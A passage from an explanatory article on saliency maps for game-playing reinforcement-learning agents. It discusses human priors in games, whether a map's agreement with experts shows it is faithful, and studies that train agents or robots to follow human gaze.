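| Empty space textured like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| The same, with every platform and ladder different | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| All these visual clues hidden | 20 | 40 |

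In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before trying the door, but with plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key first.

The game was too big for the learning agents of the time, so Dubey and colleagues tested an agent on a smaller one. The agent needed about 4 million actions, and this did not change significantly when the researchers disguised the familiar objects, hid them among decoys or textured the empty space. It took nearly twice as long only when platforms no longer looked like other platforms, and ladders no longer looked like other ladders. The researchers attribute this to the agent's convolutional network, which applies the same filters across the whole image and so has a built-in tendency to treat similar-looking things alike. Their averages include only the training runs that succeeded.

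Dubey and colleagues measured how quickly people and agents learn and didn't draw any saliency maps, but their results help explain why a map can be so persuasive. When a map highlights a row of spikes, a viewer who already knows that spikes are dangerous concludes that the agent is avoiding them. In the misleading version of the game, the spikes looked like ice cream. An agent trained on that version could learn the same jumps and produce an equally bright map, but a viewer would probably say that the agent wanted the ice cream.

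Human expectations about the game itself can also be wrong. In another of their games, a robot stood near a princess, and invisible rewards were placed elsewhere on the screen. The 30 human players went straight to the princess, which ended the game. An agent moving at random collected almost four times as much reward. A saliency map for a policy that had found the hidden rewards might mark empty space, and most people would consider that map worse than one that marked the princess.

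### From "the map matches experts" to "the map is faithful"

Written out in full, the argument from agreement to faithfulness goes like this:

1. Experts mark the parts of the position that make a move good.
2. The agent plays that move.
3. The agent's choice depends on the parts that make the move good.
4. The saliency map marks the same parts as the experts.
5. Therefore, the map marks what the agent's choice depends on.

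The conclusion follows if all four premises are true. The first is only roughly true, particularly when gaze is used as a proxy for an expert's judgement, because gaze leaves out whatever players remember or notice in their peripheral vision. The second and fourth are easy to check. The third is the weak point, since it assumes that the agent chooses its moves for the same reasons as the experts. The Pong agents that followed their opponent made good moves for other reasons.

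The third premise can be reasonably defended in chess. In a sharp tactical puzzle, the winning move works only because of a few particular pieces. A program that calculates the whole line must take those pieces into account, or it couldn't tell the winning move from a blunder. The premise is therefore fairly safe for Stockfish. It is less safe for a network that chooses a move without search, because familiar patterns may be enough to suggest the right move. It is also less safe in most Atari games, where an agent can arrive at the same joystick movement in many ways.

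Even where the defence works, we learn little about the map from it. The experts' marks stay the same whichever agent plays the move and whatever its reasons. If we already knew that an agent relies on exactly the pieces experts would mark, we could ask the experts instead of making a map.

Agreement can still be evidence that a map is faithful, depending on how often unfaithful maps also agree. Suppose 80% of faithful maps match the experts, but so do 60% of unfaithful ones, because many methods tend to highlight large moving objects near the action. If a map starts with a 50% chance of being faithful, a match raises that to only 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6) ≈ 57%, while a mismatch lowers it to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.4) ≈ 33%. These figures are invented, but they show that a mismatch can be more informative than a match.

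A mismatch is therefore a good reason to investigate, because either the map is wrong or the agent is playing for reasons that people wouldn't expect. Researchers found the Pong shortcut this way. Tests with people can also measure things that a faithfulness test can't. For example, a coach who wants to teach tactics needs to know whether students solve more puzzles with a map, and the chess study measured that directly.

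### Training agents on human gaze

Some researchers now train agents to attend to where people look. This should make the agents' saliency maps more plausible, but it might not change what the agents need. *Neurosymbolic Imitation Learning with Human Guidance* (2026) sorts the existing methods into three families. Some penalize the network for attending to places where people don't look, some mask or crop the input according to predicted gaze, and some train the network to predict gaze along with the action. The agent still receives the whole screen in all of these methods except masking and cropping.

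Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, use a penalty. They recorded 1,160 minutes of people playing 15 Atari games and trained agents to copy the players' actions while reducing

imitation error + λ × (average squared difference between activation map and gaze map)

where the activation map shows how strongly the network's last convolutional layer responds at each place on the screen, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. They trained agents on the ordinary games and on versions that displayed the player's previous action on the screen. Players often repeat an action, so an agent can copy many of their moves by reading this display, but it then plays badly on its own.

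Compared with plain imitation, the gaze penalty raised scores by an average of 13% in the ordinary games and 27% in the games with the misleading display, so it changed how the agents play and not just how their maps look. The drop in score when the display is added roughly measures how much an agent depends on it. This drop averaged about 30% for the plain agents and about 22% for the gaze-trained agents. The penalty seems to have reduced the dependence without removing it, and in a few games, such as Phoenix, the gaze-trained agents' scores fell slightly more than the plain agents' scores. Showing a trained agent false previous actions during play would measure the dependence directly.

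Banayeeanzade and colleagues also present the activation maps of their driving agents as better explanations, because they highlight cyclists and oncoming cars. But training had pushed those maps towards human gaze, so the resemblance isn't evidence that they are faithful. The size of an activation doesn't show how much the network uses it. An activation of 0.01 that the next layer multiplies by 100 has the same effect as an activation of 1 that it multiplies by 1. The misleading display can therefore be dark on the map even when the network relies on it.

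They prove that an agent would ignore misleading features if human gaze ignored them and the network's internal representation of the screen contained only the gaze map. This guarantee doesn't cover the agents they trained. They acknowledge that an agent meeting these conditions couldn't play well, because choosing an action takes more information than where a person is looking.

Pani, Yuan and colleagues (2026) applied a similar penalty to robots in *GazeAct*. They recorded the gaze of people operating a robot by remote control and used it to train policies for 18 tasks, such as placing a cup on a plate. Success rose from 55.8% to 66.8% in familiar scenes, and from 40.3% to 50.3% when the researchers moved objects, changed their appearance or added new ones. Because the gain was about the same in both conditions, it shows that the robots became more capable, but not that they relied less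 on the things that changed.

Their controls do show that human gaze itself helped. In six of the tasks, average success rose from 59.5% without a penalty to 73.5% with real gaze and 67.2% with gaze predicted by another network. It fell to 55.5% when the penalty favoured the centre of the picture, and to 49.5% when it favoured all areas equally. But making the penalty for not matching human gaze 10,000 times as strong reduced success to 38.0%.

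Masking part of the input ensures that an agent cannot use it. Krauss and Yairi trained agents by reinforcement learning on about 16% of the screen's encoded features, chosen by predicted human gaze. On a scale where random play scores 0 and an agent with the full view scores 1, these agents averaged 0.52. With a mask learned from human actions, also averaging 16%, agents scored 1.10, not significantly different from the full view. To play well, agents evidently need information from outside the places people look, even when the gaze map covers the last three seconds of looking.

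The comparison isn't perfectly even. The gaze mask kept or removed each feature completely, while the action mask could also dim features. Krauss and Yairi point out that the action mask could also leak hidden information, because it comes from a network that takes the whole screen as input.

They also trained agents with the action mask reversed, so that it most strongly suppressed the features most useful for predicting human actions. These agents still averaged 0.68, and in Freeway they did about as well as agents with the full view.
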